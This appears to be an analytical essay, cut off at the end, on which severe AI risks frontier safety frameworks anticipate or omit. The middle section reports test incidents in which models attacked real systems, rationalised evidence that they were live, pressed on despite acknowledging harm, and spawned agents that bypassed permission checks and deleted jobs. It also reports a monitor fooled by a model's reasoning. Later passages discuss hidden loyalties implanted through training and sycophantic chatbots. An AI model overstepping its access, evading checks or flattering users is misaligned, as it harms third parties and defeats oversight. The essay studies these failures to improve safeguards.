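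The threshold for new weapons is harder to assess because Anthropic changed it in May 2026. The old test was whether a model could "significantly help" well-equipped attackers, and the new one is whether it could replace scarce experts. Anthropic said in its August risk report that its models might give well-equipped attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Under the old wording, Anthropic might have had to say that its models had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz worries that the new test ignores every way of helping an attacker except replacing an expert.

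The same report disclosed a serious failure in the safeguards. Anthropic pays contractors to talk with its models and rate the answers, and from May 2025 until April 2026 the biological filters did not run on any of those conversations. About 50,000 contractors had this access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. Most of the contractors could discuss whatever they liked. Outside vendors vetted them, but many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less skilled attackers in Anthropic's threat model. Anthropic thought someone with bad intentions could probably have been hired.

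The cause was a setting meant for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have blocked, so the problem did not appear in the logs that reviewers normally checked.

Anthropic later had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, or about one for every 111,000 exchanges. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 from the exercises. A few involved knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses, but none was clearly concerning.

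Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real danger, partly because most of the conversations were short and an attacker would probably need help over many weeks. Mowshowitz disagrees with part of that reasoning, because someone stuck on a single problem might need only one good answer. The review is reassuring about ordinary contractors, but it would have missed anyone whose questions Sonnet 5 did not flag as suspicious.

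In hindsight, Anthropic raised its February risk rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz thought such unknown issues were the right thing to worry about. If someone told him they had got past the filters, he would think it quite likely that they had found a route with no filters.

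Anthropic had already named the right danger, so a longer list would not have helped. It had also set a threshold and adopted a sensible safeguard, but it failed to check that the safeguard was running everywhere. Routinely testing every way to access the model might have revealed the gap.

### Models that acted without permission

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests. They usually got in by basic means, such as reusing passwords or keys left exposed. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a hacking test.

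Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents, then a fourth that the first search had missed. All four happened in exercises built by one outside partner. The models were told to retrieve secret information from a practice target and that they had no internet access. But a setup mistake had left them connected, and they attacked other organizations' real systems.

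Anthropic (2026) found that the models in these incidents tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they were willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic had first said that the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation, but it withdrew that explanation for the most serious case, which involved Mythos 5. When researchers reran parts of that episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged that it might do harm and usually carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

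In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access and removed their usual safeguards. It ran one challenge 122 times. According to ai.rud.is, models took 19 actions against real people or organizations across ten of those runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

Problems also occurred outside hacking tests. In one case, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Nobody was monitoring these agents, so Anthropic learned of them only because of the damage. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live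 internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Several frameworks have a category that seems to cover such behavior, usually under loss of control. Anthropic's sabotage threshold is the closest match, and Anthropic had already judged in April that it applied to Mythos Preview and some earlier models. The threshold led to a risk assessment, which rated the risk very low, but not to a check of whether the test environments were sealed.

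The sabotage threshold covers deliberate tampering, but in these incidents the models were trying to finish their assigned exercises. Anthropic found no sign that they had goals of their own or tried to evade oversight. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's focus on intentional harm was too narrow, since most of the trouble at OpenAI leading up to the Hugging Face break-in was incidental. Google's threshold for stealth and situational awareness would probably have missed these cases too, because the models weren't hiding.

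A cyber threshold would not have separated the models that misbehaved from those that didn't. OpenAI simulated the Hugging Face situation, with traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Without its normal safeguards, Sol went for the traps in 56% of tests, while the more capable Astra never did. In one of Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The deciding factor was the models' propensity to misbehave, which most thresholds don't measure. Every recent model would have crossed a capability threshold low enough to catch these incidents.

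Anthropic's pre-release audits of propensity also gave no warning of misbehavior this severe, partly because the company had never tried an exercise that mixed real and simulated clues and had no permitted solution. Even one of its newer monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident when tested on it, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

Most frameworks use tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, but in these incidents the damage happened during testing. Companies had removed the usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities. OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but they apparently weren't in place during the test.

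The incidents changed decisions more than any threshold had. Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models by third parties, briefly paused its own hacking tests, and stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it asked testing partners to check that their environments were sealed and to state exactly which systems a model may access. It had spent the spring strengthening its own defenses but had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. METR is investigating the four incidents independently.

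### New weaknesses in encryption

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had made the discoveries separately and told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the weaknesses did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies will switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than planned.

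The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) that British officials had confirmed that the discovery was valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use.

None of the three leading developers' frameworks clearly covers a discovery of this kind. A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold by producing working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack from start to finish. Finding a mathematical weakness meets neither condition until someone uses the weakness in an attack. A model that is very good at mathematics but poor at operating a computer could therefore find one and stay below the threshold.

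Google's wording is broader and covers help with high-impact attacks that would cause severe additional harm. This could include a weakness in encryption, if Google's staff considered cryptography in their testing. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, but its threshold for automated research applies to fields where rapid progress could threaten international security, plausibly including cryptography. However, a model meets that threshold only if it can replace or greatly accelerate whole teams of top researchers, and one important result isn't enough to show that.

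The usual safeguards also fit the problem poorly. They protect a model from theft and limit who can use it, but here the danger lies in knowledge that someone could steal by copying a few pages. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so others may find them too. The companies' response looks more like how security researchers handle a newly discovered flaw than anything in a frontier safety framework.

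The developers can fairly say that attacks on encryption fall under cyberattack, which they had listed. But a category is much less useful if staff must decide after a discovery whether it applies. The developers could easily add a sentence about attacks on encryption to their cyber thresholds, which would also require them to decide in advance whom to tell about such a discovery.

### Harm to the people who use chatbots

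Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) describes their claim that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

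The courts have not decided whether the allegations are true. Even if they all are, they would not meet any catastrophic-risk threshold. A hundred suicides after separate conversations would fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and they would not count under California's SB 53 because they would not be a single incident.

Developers do test for some of these harms outside their frameworks. OpenAI reports that Astra applies safety rules for users under 18 more consistently than Sol. Anthropic tests how its models affect users' wellbeing, but it put the results for Mythos Preview in an appendix because so few people would talk to that model. These tests can lead to improvements, but developers haven't published how bad a result would have to be to stop a release, so the tests give a company less reason to delay a popular product.

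This omission was deliberate and defensible in a document about catastrophes, since a team preparing for pandemics may be the wrong one to judge how a chatbot should talk to a lonely teenager. But dependence and delusion affect people now, and the developers' most demanding commitments do not cover these problems.

### The tally

| Event | Named in advance? | Threshold reached? | Did a threshold change a decision? | Result |
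|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's hacking ability | Yes, but Anthropic only monitored it | Anthropic had none | No | Partly anticipated |
| Astra's hacking ability | Yes | Yes, Critical | Yes | Anticipated |
| Rise in AI-assisted attacks | Yes | Cheap open models were enough | No | Partly anticipated |
| Help with biological weapons | Yes | Companies could not rule it out | Yes | Anticipated |
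| Models' unauthorized actions | As loss of control | Anthropic's sabotage threshold | No, the incidents did | Partly anticipated |
| Weaknesses in encryption | Only as part of cyberattack | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Partly anticipated |
| Alleged harm to chatbot users | No | None exists | No | Missed |

The list anticipated two of the seven events, partly anticipated four and missed one. The exact count means little, because someone else could divide the events differently. The table leaves out Anthropic's filter gap, for example, because it was a failure to carry out a safeguard for a danger already on the list. The "partly" verdicts are also generous. The cyberattack category is so broad that it covers almost any misuse of a computer, so a category that covers an event deserves less credit than a threshold that specifies what staff should do.

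This selection of events favors dangers that people can see. Companies tested their models for hacking, so they noticed when the models became good at it. Families notice a death and hire lawyers. A slow loss of skill among people who rely on AI, or a model that hid what it was doing, might not show up in any incident report.

The larger difficulty is that two years is too short a time to judge lists that developers wrote for catastrophes. If the annual chance of an AI-assisted biological catastrophe were 1%, the chance of two years without one would be 98%. If the annual chance were 10%, the chance of two years without one would still be 81%. The absence of such a catastrophe in 2025 and 2026 therefore does little to distinguish a small risk from a large one, and it can't show whether the biological safeguards prevented anything.

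Smaller events are better evidence of how the frameworks work in practice. The break-ins during tests did limited damage, but they showed that companies had left their models connected to the internet for months without noticing. A company could make the same mistake with a far more capable model, whatever categories were on its list.

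## Which severe risks are on nobody's list?

A risk is on nobody's list if no developer, institute or law sets a threshold for it that can hold a model back. By this test, harmful manipulation is on a list, because Google has an exploratory threshold for it and the EU code names it. Safety institutes can't put a risk on the list alone, because they have no power to stop a release. They can still monitor the risk, so someone might notice it getting worse, whereas nobody monitors a risk that is missing entirely.

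The EU code makes the test slightly less clear-cut, because a company could in principle hold back a model over one of the further systemic risks that the code requires it to look for. But OpenAI's published framework for complying with the code has no categories beyond the four named there.

A closed list of risks matters more once a law depends on it. *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a June proposal written mainly for the US government, would have large developers test for biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control and automated research. It includes hacking even though Anthropic's own policy has no threshold for it. Under one option, a government agency could prohibit releases if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe in one of those four categories, but not because of any other danger, however severe. Anthropic expects the categories to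 need adjusting over time, but the annual review it recommends is of which developers the law should cover.

### What the coverage studies counted

Researchers at MIT have made the broadest attempt to identify which risks governments neglect. For *The AI risk repository* (2024), they collected 1,725 categories and subcategories of risk from 74 documents. Their taxonomy now has 24 kinds of risk. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2025), Mylius, Slattery and colleagues applied the taxonomy to more than 950 laws, standards and similar documents. They compared five language models with six human reviewers on a few documents, chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had it classify the rest.

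*The MIT AI Governance Map*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, extends the work to more than 1,000 documents as of March 2026. The risks covered in the fewest documents are AI welfare and rights, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human effort, concentration of power, and environmental harm. Most of the documents are American, and many are only proposals. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to count a document as covering a risk when the document only uses the language of governance, so the real coverage may be even lower.

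*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives exact counts for 684 US federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. For each of 24 risks, it separates documents that mention the risk from those that describe specific measures against it, typically in a paragraph or more. The table shows ten of these risks.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
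|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 24 |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 16 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 21 | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |
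| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

Counts like these measure attention, which is a different thing from a gate. More than twice as many documents mention overreliance as mention AI pursuing its own goals, yet several developers have thresholds for loss of control and none has one for emotional dependence. The bottom of the table is more informative. Across six years of federal documents, just one describes detailed measures against concentration of power, and one against multi-agent risks. (Whether AI welfare belongs among the severe risks depends on whether AI systems can be harmed at all, which nobody knows.)

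Hung and colleagues draw cautious conclusions from this because their collection leaves out general laws that apply to AI, which could include those on fraud, monopoly or treason. It also gives a bill that never became law the same weight as a major executive order.

*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) reaches a similar result by a rougher method. Franklin scored how well 21 laws, frameworks and other instruments cover 29 risks, from 0 if the instrument ignores the risk to 3 if it has both rules and enforcement for it. The average score was 0.64, and economic and societal risks scored especially low. These are one person's scores, so they are best read as support for the MIT counts.

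Tests also have gaps. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined 194,955 questions from six test sets, most of which leading developers cite in their reports. A language model labeled each question with the capabilities and tendencies it tests, chosen from those the EU code tells developers to consider. Its labels agreed well with human experts' labels on a sample of 597 questions. The researchers then grouped the labels under the code's four risks.

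| Risk in the EU code | Questions | Share of all questions | What most of them test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | Factual errors and social bias |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | Tendency to cause harm or break the law |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | Tendency to break the law |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | Knowledge of ethical theories |

The figure for manipulation is nearly meaningless. Only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the total, concern the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. The low figures for weapons and hacking are also less alarming than they look, because the sample leaves out specialized tests. The sample has 17 questions on CBRN capabilities, while OpenAI asked Astra 646 biology questions in just four sets. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also commission confidential evaluations.

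Their most useful result here is that they found no questions about AI systems colluding, and none about them failing to coordinate or coming into conflict. The EU code mentions both tendencies, but no developer's gated categories make up for the missing tests.

When a risk is missing from a company's list, outsiders have trouble telling whether the company considered and rejected it or never thought of it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies on whether they justify what they exclude. One company's framework scored 10% on that measure. The company had written that it needed to consider "speculative risks", but it left out loss of control and automated AI research without explaining why.

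### Seizure of power by a small group

Anyone trying to take over a country by force has always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and any of them might refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check by doing their work. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that openly obey one person. The leaders of an AI company could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for strategy, hacking and weapons design, while everyone else had only weaker ones.

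The hardest route to spot is a hidden loyalty. Someone with access to training teaches a model to behave normally, including in tests, but to serve one person's interests when it has a good opportunity. Governments and armies then adopt the model because it seems trustworthy. If the model helps train its successors, it may pass the loyalty to them.

Political strategy is probably the closest to this danger of the nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues described in 2023, but none of the first three frameworks included it. The EU code mentions concentration of power only as an example of a further risk that a company might find.

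Anthropic goes further, justifying its threshold for automated research partly by the danger of "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". Its February 2026 *Risk Report* extends this concern to the balance of power within nations. Anthropic recommends that developers of models past that threshold make a strong case that even malicious insiders with the most access couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". The passage is remarkable because Anthropic's chief executive helps to approve the document, but it is a recommendation for the whole industry and not a promise by Anthropic.

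Anthropic's plans include a partial check. For models past the threshold, it intends to keep records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for worrying behavior by staff and for training data or methods that conflict with the constitution, its public document on how its models should behave. An attempt to train in a hidden loyalty might well leave such traces. But the threshold is based on a model's ability to do research, and a much weaker model could carry a hidden loyalty.

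Anthropic designed its current security with other attackers in mind. In May 2025 the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security standard must stop. It reasoned that the biological threat came from large numbers of users getting access to an unguarded model, so a few employees who might steal one made little difference. That reasoning is sensible for biological weapons but backwards for a seizure of power, where a few employees are the threat.

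A developer could fairly reply that a coup depends on armies, courts and ambitions that no model test can measure. Governments and businesses also want to buy many of the abilities that would help with a coup, such as planning and logistics, and most large developers already have thresholds for the most dangerous one, hacking. A threshold enforced by a company's leaders would also be poor protection against a coup involving those leaders.

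These points apply much less to hidden loyalties, which are a property of a particular model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model with a concealed goal and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The team that failed could talk to the model but had no access to its inner workings or training data. The goal in that exercise was harmless, and a determined conspirator would hide a loyalty better. Still, the exercise shows that a developer could run such an audit before release, and that an outside auditor would need more access than an ordinary customer gets.

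### Gradual loss of human influence

People could lose control of their societies without a coup or any AI system disobeying, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. A government funded by income tax has reason to want healthy, educated citizens who can find jobs. It also needs some of them to staff its offices and serve in its army. If AI did most of this work, the government could neglect its citizens with much less harm to itself. Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since their rulers often depend less on public consent.

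These changes are more worrying together because they can reinforce one another. Companies that replace workers with AI grow richer and can lobby for rules that favor further replacement. Citizens have less money and bargaining power to object, and they may also be getting their news and advice from AI. This can happen without anyone intending it, since each company that automates a job may be acting reasonably, knowing that a rival will do it otherwise.

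Separate projects monitor parts of this risk. The UK institute studies societal resilience, and Anthropic's Economic Index tracks the use of AI at work, but neither can delay or block a model's release.

There is a good case for leaving gradual disempowerment off the lists. It doesn't begin at any particular level of AI ability, so it is hard to see what a developer would test for. If one company withheld a model because of its effect on jobs, employers would buy a competitor's. The prediction itself is also open to dispute. People who own shares in AI companies or receive a generous public income might keep a good deal of influence without working, and voters could demand such an income while they still have the power to get it. AI advisers that were loyal to their users might also help ordinary people defend their interests.

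But those replies all depend on someone acting in time, and a slow decline gives no obvious moment to act. A government could set a threshold for its country, similar to those set for AI models. For example, it could track the share of its revenue that comes from taxing people's work and agree in advance on what it will do if that share falls below a certain level.

### Failures among many AI systems

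On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, as automated trading programs reacted to a large sale and to one another. No single program had to malfunction. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about AI agents that negotiate, trade and run systems on behalf of different people. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, and agents with opposed goals may end up in destructive conflict. Agents that cooperate too well may collude against the public, for example by keeping prices high. An error or a malicious instruction can also spread from one agent to the next.

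A developer that tests models one at a time could miss all of this. Testing every combination isn't feasible, because a thousand different agents can form 499,500 pairs and even more groups of three or more. Many of the agents will also belong to companies that don't share their models with one another.

Multi-agent risks get much less attention from officials than from experts. The 272 experts the MIT project surveyed in late 2025 judged several sectors of the economy highly vulnerable to these risks, according to Hung and colleagues. Only nine of the 684 federal documents mention them. Developers consider a narrow version of the problem. Anthropic, for example, lists "limited opportunity for collusion" among its reasons for thinking that Claude Opus 4.6 could not undermine its own safety assessment. This covers AI systems helping one another deceive Anthropic, which falls under loss of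 control, but not accidents among agents with different owners.

The best reason to leave multi-agent failures off a developer's list is that the developer doesn't control most of the agents. Whoever connects them is better placed to add limits, and the Australian government has started there. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), prepared for its industry department, provides a framework for deploying agents across organizational boundaries.

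Developers are responsible for one part of the problem, which is that a million agents running on the same model may all make the same mistake at once. Before releasing a new model, a company could put many copies of it into a simulated market or computer network and see whether they do worse together than alone. Anthropic's trouble with the agents on its computing cluster is a reason for companies to run this test on their own systems too.

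### Emotional dependence and delusion

Alleged harm to chatbot users was the only kind of event in 2025 and 2026 that the developers' lists missed completely. The suspected cause is that chatbots tend to agree with users, because developers train them partly on what users like and users tend to like agreement. A chatbot that keeps agreeing with someone who is losing touch with reality can strengthen the delusion over weeks of conversation, including at night when no friend is awake to disagree. A lonely person may also come to prefer the chatbot to other people.

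OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so those shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures don't show how many of them ChatGPT made worse. Some people would have a mental illness whatever software they used, and some may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress.

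A four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI (Fang and colleagues, 2025) had the same problem. Among its 981 participants, those who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but the loneliness could have come first.

If chatbots had a billion users and gravely harmed even one in 100,000 of them each year, they would harm 10,000 people a year. Like other gradual harms, though, this one would probably not meet OpenAI's criteria for a gated category.

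Developers monitor this risk more closely than any other in this section. Anthropic assigns suicide, self-harm and "the encouragement of user delusions" to its Safeguards research, outside its framework for catastrophes. OpenAI has come close to setting a rule for when such harms would block a release. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, then withdrew it within days. The update had done well in tests and user trials, although some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company promised to treat problems of behavior, including personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, but it did not say how bad they would have to be. This commitment is better than nothing, but a company under pressure to release can always decide that a problem isn't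 bad enough.

The argument for keeping this off a catastrophe list, that ordinary product safety deals with it better, is mostly persuasive. A company can correct a chatbot in days, as OpenAI did, and doctors, parents and courts can see the victims. Legislators have also treated it as a product safety problem. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. But the law regulates how companies run their products and doesn't require new models to pass any test.

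Developers could also write a release threshold for this risk more easily than for most risks that already have one. Testers could play users whose delusions grow over long conversations and count how often the model encourages those delusions. The company could then refuse to release a model that did worse than its predecessor by more than a stated margin. This rule would have had a fair chance of stopping the GPT-4o update.

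### Automated research outside AI

A model that could do the work of a large weapons laboratory might give one country a decisive military lead before others could respond, or prompt a rival to attack before that lead was secure. Rapid progress in robotics or energy could have similar effects. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes all these fields, along with AI itself, so the risk is formally on a list already.

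In practice, the threshold covers only AI research, because both of Anthropic's tests for it concern AI research. Anthropic's promises to delay a model depend on these tests, so they would not apply to a model that could run a missile program but was only a fair AI researcher. Anthropic's proposal for legislation is even narrower, covering automated research only where that research could accelerate or amplify biological weapons, hacking or loss of control.

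AI research is easier to assess than the other fields and, as Anthropic points out, probably suits the current strengths of AI systems. A warning in AI research might also serve as a warning for the other fields. Experiments with engines or explosives take time and equipment no matter how clever the designer is, which should slow progress in those fields and give people longer to react.

The assumption that AI research comes first is the weak point, because some fields need very little equipment. The weaknesses in encryption that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December came from research outside AI, and the companies found them before either had announced that it could automate its own laboratories. Weapons design that relies mainly on simulation might also advance early.

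The closest official coverage comes from the US government's TRAINS Taskforce. Its subjects include conventional military capabilities, although the government may want those capabilities for itself.

### What the omissions share

Hung and colleagues found that federal documents tend to have gaps where harms are technically or politically complex, indirect or cumulative, or where nobody is clearly responsible. The five risks above fit that description fairly well, though in different ways. The table compares them with two risks that developers do gate. The entries are judgments, and several could reasonably be reversed.

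| Risk | Slow to build up | Many causes | Belongs to no single model | Implicates those who write the lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure of power | Not necessarily | Partly | No | Yes |
| Gradual loss of influence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Failures among many systems | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Dependence and delusion | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Automated research outside AI | Partly | No | No | Governments especially |
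| Biological weapons (gated) | No | No | No | No |
| AI research automation (gated) | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |

No single feature explains all five omissions. Coups and market crashes can happen quickly, so slowness doesn't explain why they are left out. A hidden loyalty is a property of one model, so its omission can't be explained by harm that arises across many models. Biological weapons have none of the four features, which may be why almost everyone lists them. The attacker is an outsider, the harm is sudden, and the developer can reduce the risk by blocking certain answers.

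Companies gate AI research automation even though they are the ones doing it, and Anthropic raised the subject of restraining its own chief executive without any law requiring it to. Both are evidence against the simple theory that companies leave out whatever would embarrass them. Self-interest may affect their choices less directly. A company's staff spend their days thinking about how other people might misuse a model, and they are less often prompted to think of their employer, or of customers who seem happy, as part of the danger.

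The usual methods for finding hazards have trouble with the same risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes one in which analysts start from a possible disaster and work backward to its sources. This method is useful when a field is very uncertain, but it is poorly suited to dangers that arise when many parties react to one another, as competing companies do. Google uses a version of it to choose its categories. Even a careful team could miss gradual disempowerment with this method, because there is no single disaster to start from.

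### The wrong tool, or the wrong body

One defense of the current lists is that frontier safety frameworks exist to decide whether a particular model is safe to build and release, and that these five risks need other tools. This is right for gradual disempowerment and for most failures among agents with different owners, because taxes, labor law and market rules can reach the whole system, while a threshold at one company can't. For example, after the crash of 2010, US regulators introduced automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares, which work no matter which program is responsible.

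A developer can test a single model for hidden loyalties or a tendency to encourage delusions before releasing it. So these two risks are missing from the gated lists for some reason other than model testing being the wrong tool. Automated weapons research is an intermediate case, because testing one model would be informative but only a government could run the test properly.

Sending a risk to another body also helps only if that body takes it up. Several bodies, including state legislatures and attorneys general, have taken up the risks of chatbots, and Australia has started on those of agents. For gradual disempowerment, there is research and some data on jobs, but no government has said what change in the data would make it act. Hung and colleagues also note that legislation can be slow. One measure they studied took 664 days from proposal to enactment, while OpenAI replaced GPT-5 with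 GPT-5.1 in under 100 days.

Responsibility for preventing people from using AI to seize power is the hardest to assign, because the obvious supervisors could try to seize power themselves. A government can monitor a company's executives, but a president might also want a model that is loyal to him or her. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend dividing oversight among several parties, with outside audits for hidden loyalties and several independent groups sharing access to the most capable systems.

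Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, must approve the outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports and can demand a review at any time. But the reviewers comment on what is in the report, which only has to cover threats that Anthropic has already listed.

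## Does sharing one list make it likelier that everyone misses the same risk?

Most of the severe risks that developers leave out are missing from governments' lists too. A dozen companies, several safety institutes and several legislatures all make lists, but they can be relied on to catch each other's omissions only if they make their mistakes independently. Nuclear engineers have dealt with the same problem for decades.

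### Common-cause failure

A nuclear plant has several backup pumps in case one breaks. If each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts and the failures are unrelated, three pumps will all fail once in a million attempts. But if one crew serviced all three with the wrong grease, they might all fail on the same day, and having three would be little better than having one.

If developers and governments all miss the same risk because they share one list, that is a common-cause failure. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) defines such events as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". Most of the safety studies completed shortly before it was published had found that these failures added significantly to the risk of reactor core damage.

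Using different kinds of pump can reduce the risk that they all fail together, but it doesn't always. In a study of the Surry nuclear plant in Virginia, analysts found that steam could disable all three lines of a backup water system, although two of the pumps ran on electric motors and the third on a turbine. The IAEA also tells analysts to take care with components that look different but contain identical parts.

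The bodies that list AI dangers look different, but they have influenced one another. Developers borrowed from one another's frameworks, and lawmakers seem to have drawn on the results. Governments now influence developers too. OpenAI takes feedback from the US government and the European Commission on its risk assessments under the framework it wrote to meet new laws.

Two companies can also miss the same risk without copying each other's lists, if they use the same rule for choosing what to list. Cohere leaves out nuclear weapons and self-replication because it considers studies of these risks "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency", according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review by the nonprofit SaferAI. OpenAI gave much the same reason for not gating replication. A company that waits for mature research before listing a risk may wait a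 long time, because developers have less reason to pay for research on risks they don't have to test for.

### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that five bodies each have a 0.3 chance of leaving a certain severe risk off their lists. If they err independently, the chance that all five omit it is 0.3⁵, or roughly one in 400.

Now suppose that all five rely on the same influential paper, and that there is a 0.15 chance that the paper leads every one of them to omit the risk. Each body can still omit it for reasons of its own. To keep each body's total chance at 0.3, its own chance of error when the paper isn't at fault, *q*, has to satisfy this equation:

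0.15 + 0.85*q* = 0.3

So *q* is about 0.176. The chance that all five omit the risk is then:

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.176⁵ ≈ 0.15

This is some sixty times higher than before, although no single body has become any more likely to make a mistake.

Reliability engineers call the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause its beta factor. In this example it is 0.15 ÷ 0.3, or 0.5. The IAEA suggests a value of 0.1 for a first, deliberately cautious screening of plant equipment. Even at 0.1, the chance that all five bodies omit the risk would be about 13 times higher than if their omissions were independent.

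| | Independent errors | Beta factor of 0.1 | Beta factor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that any one body omits the risk | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Chance that all five omit it | 0.24% | 3.2% | 15% |
| Chance that all five list it | 17% | 19% | 32% |

A shared source also makes it likelier that all five bodies list the risk, because they tend to list or miss it together. Which effect matters more depends on whether the others act when one body reports a danger. If they act, one body finding the danger is enough, so the priority is to avoid all five missing it. If they ignore the report, an attacker can use a model from a company that has no safeguard against that danger, so it is more important that all five list it. Independent searching is therefore most useful when the searchers read and act on one another's results.

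The model simplifies by treating the five bodies as interchangeable, allowing for only one shared cause, and counting a risk as either listed or not. It also assumes that using a common source doesn't make anyone more accurate, though a good source could. Suppose the paper were so thorough that each body missed the risk only 5% of the time. On average, 4.75 of the five would list it, compared with 3.5 in the original example. But if every one of those misses came from the paper, the chance that all five missed the risk would be 5%, still about 20 times the chance for five less accurate bodies working separately.

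Nobody knows how often a body omits a severe risk, because measuring that would require a complete list of severe risks to check against. If such a list existed, bodies could use it to avoid omissions. Nuclear analysts at least have records of equipment failures, but comparable data is missing for AI. That gap matters because, according to the IAEA, European and Scandinavian exercises found that the choice of mathematical model hardly matters if analysts use consistent data.

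Analysts can also exaggerate the problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has warned that uncertainties in its modeling could lead it to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure. It wanted to revise, among other things, how analysts decide which components belong in the same group. Assuming that all AI developers think alike because their documents are similar could be the same kind of mistake.

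### The case for one list

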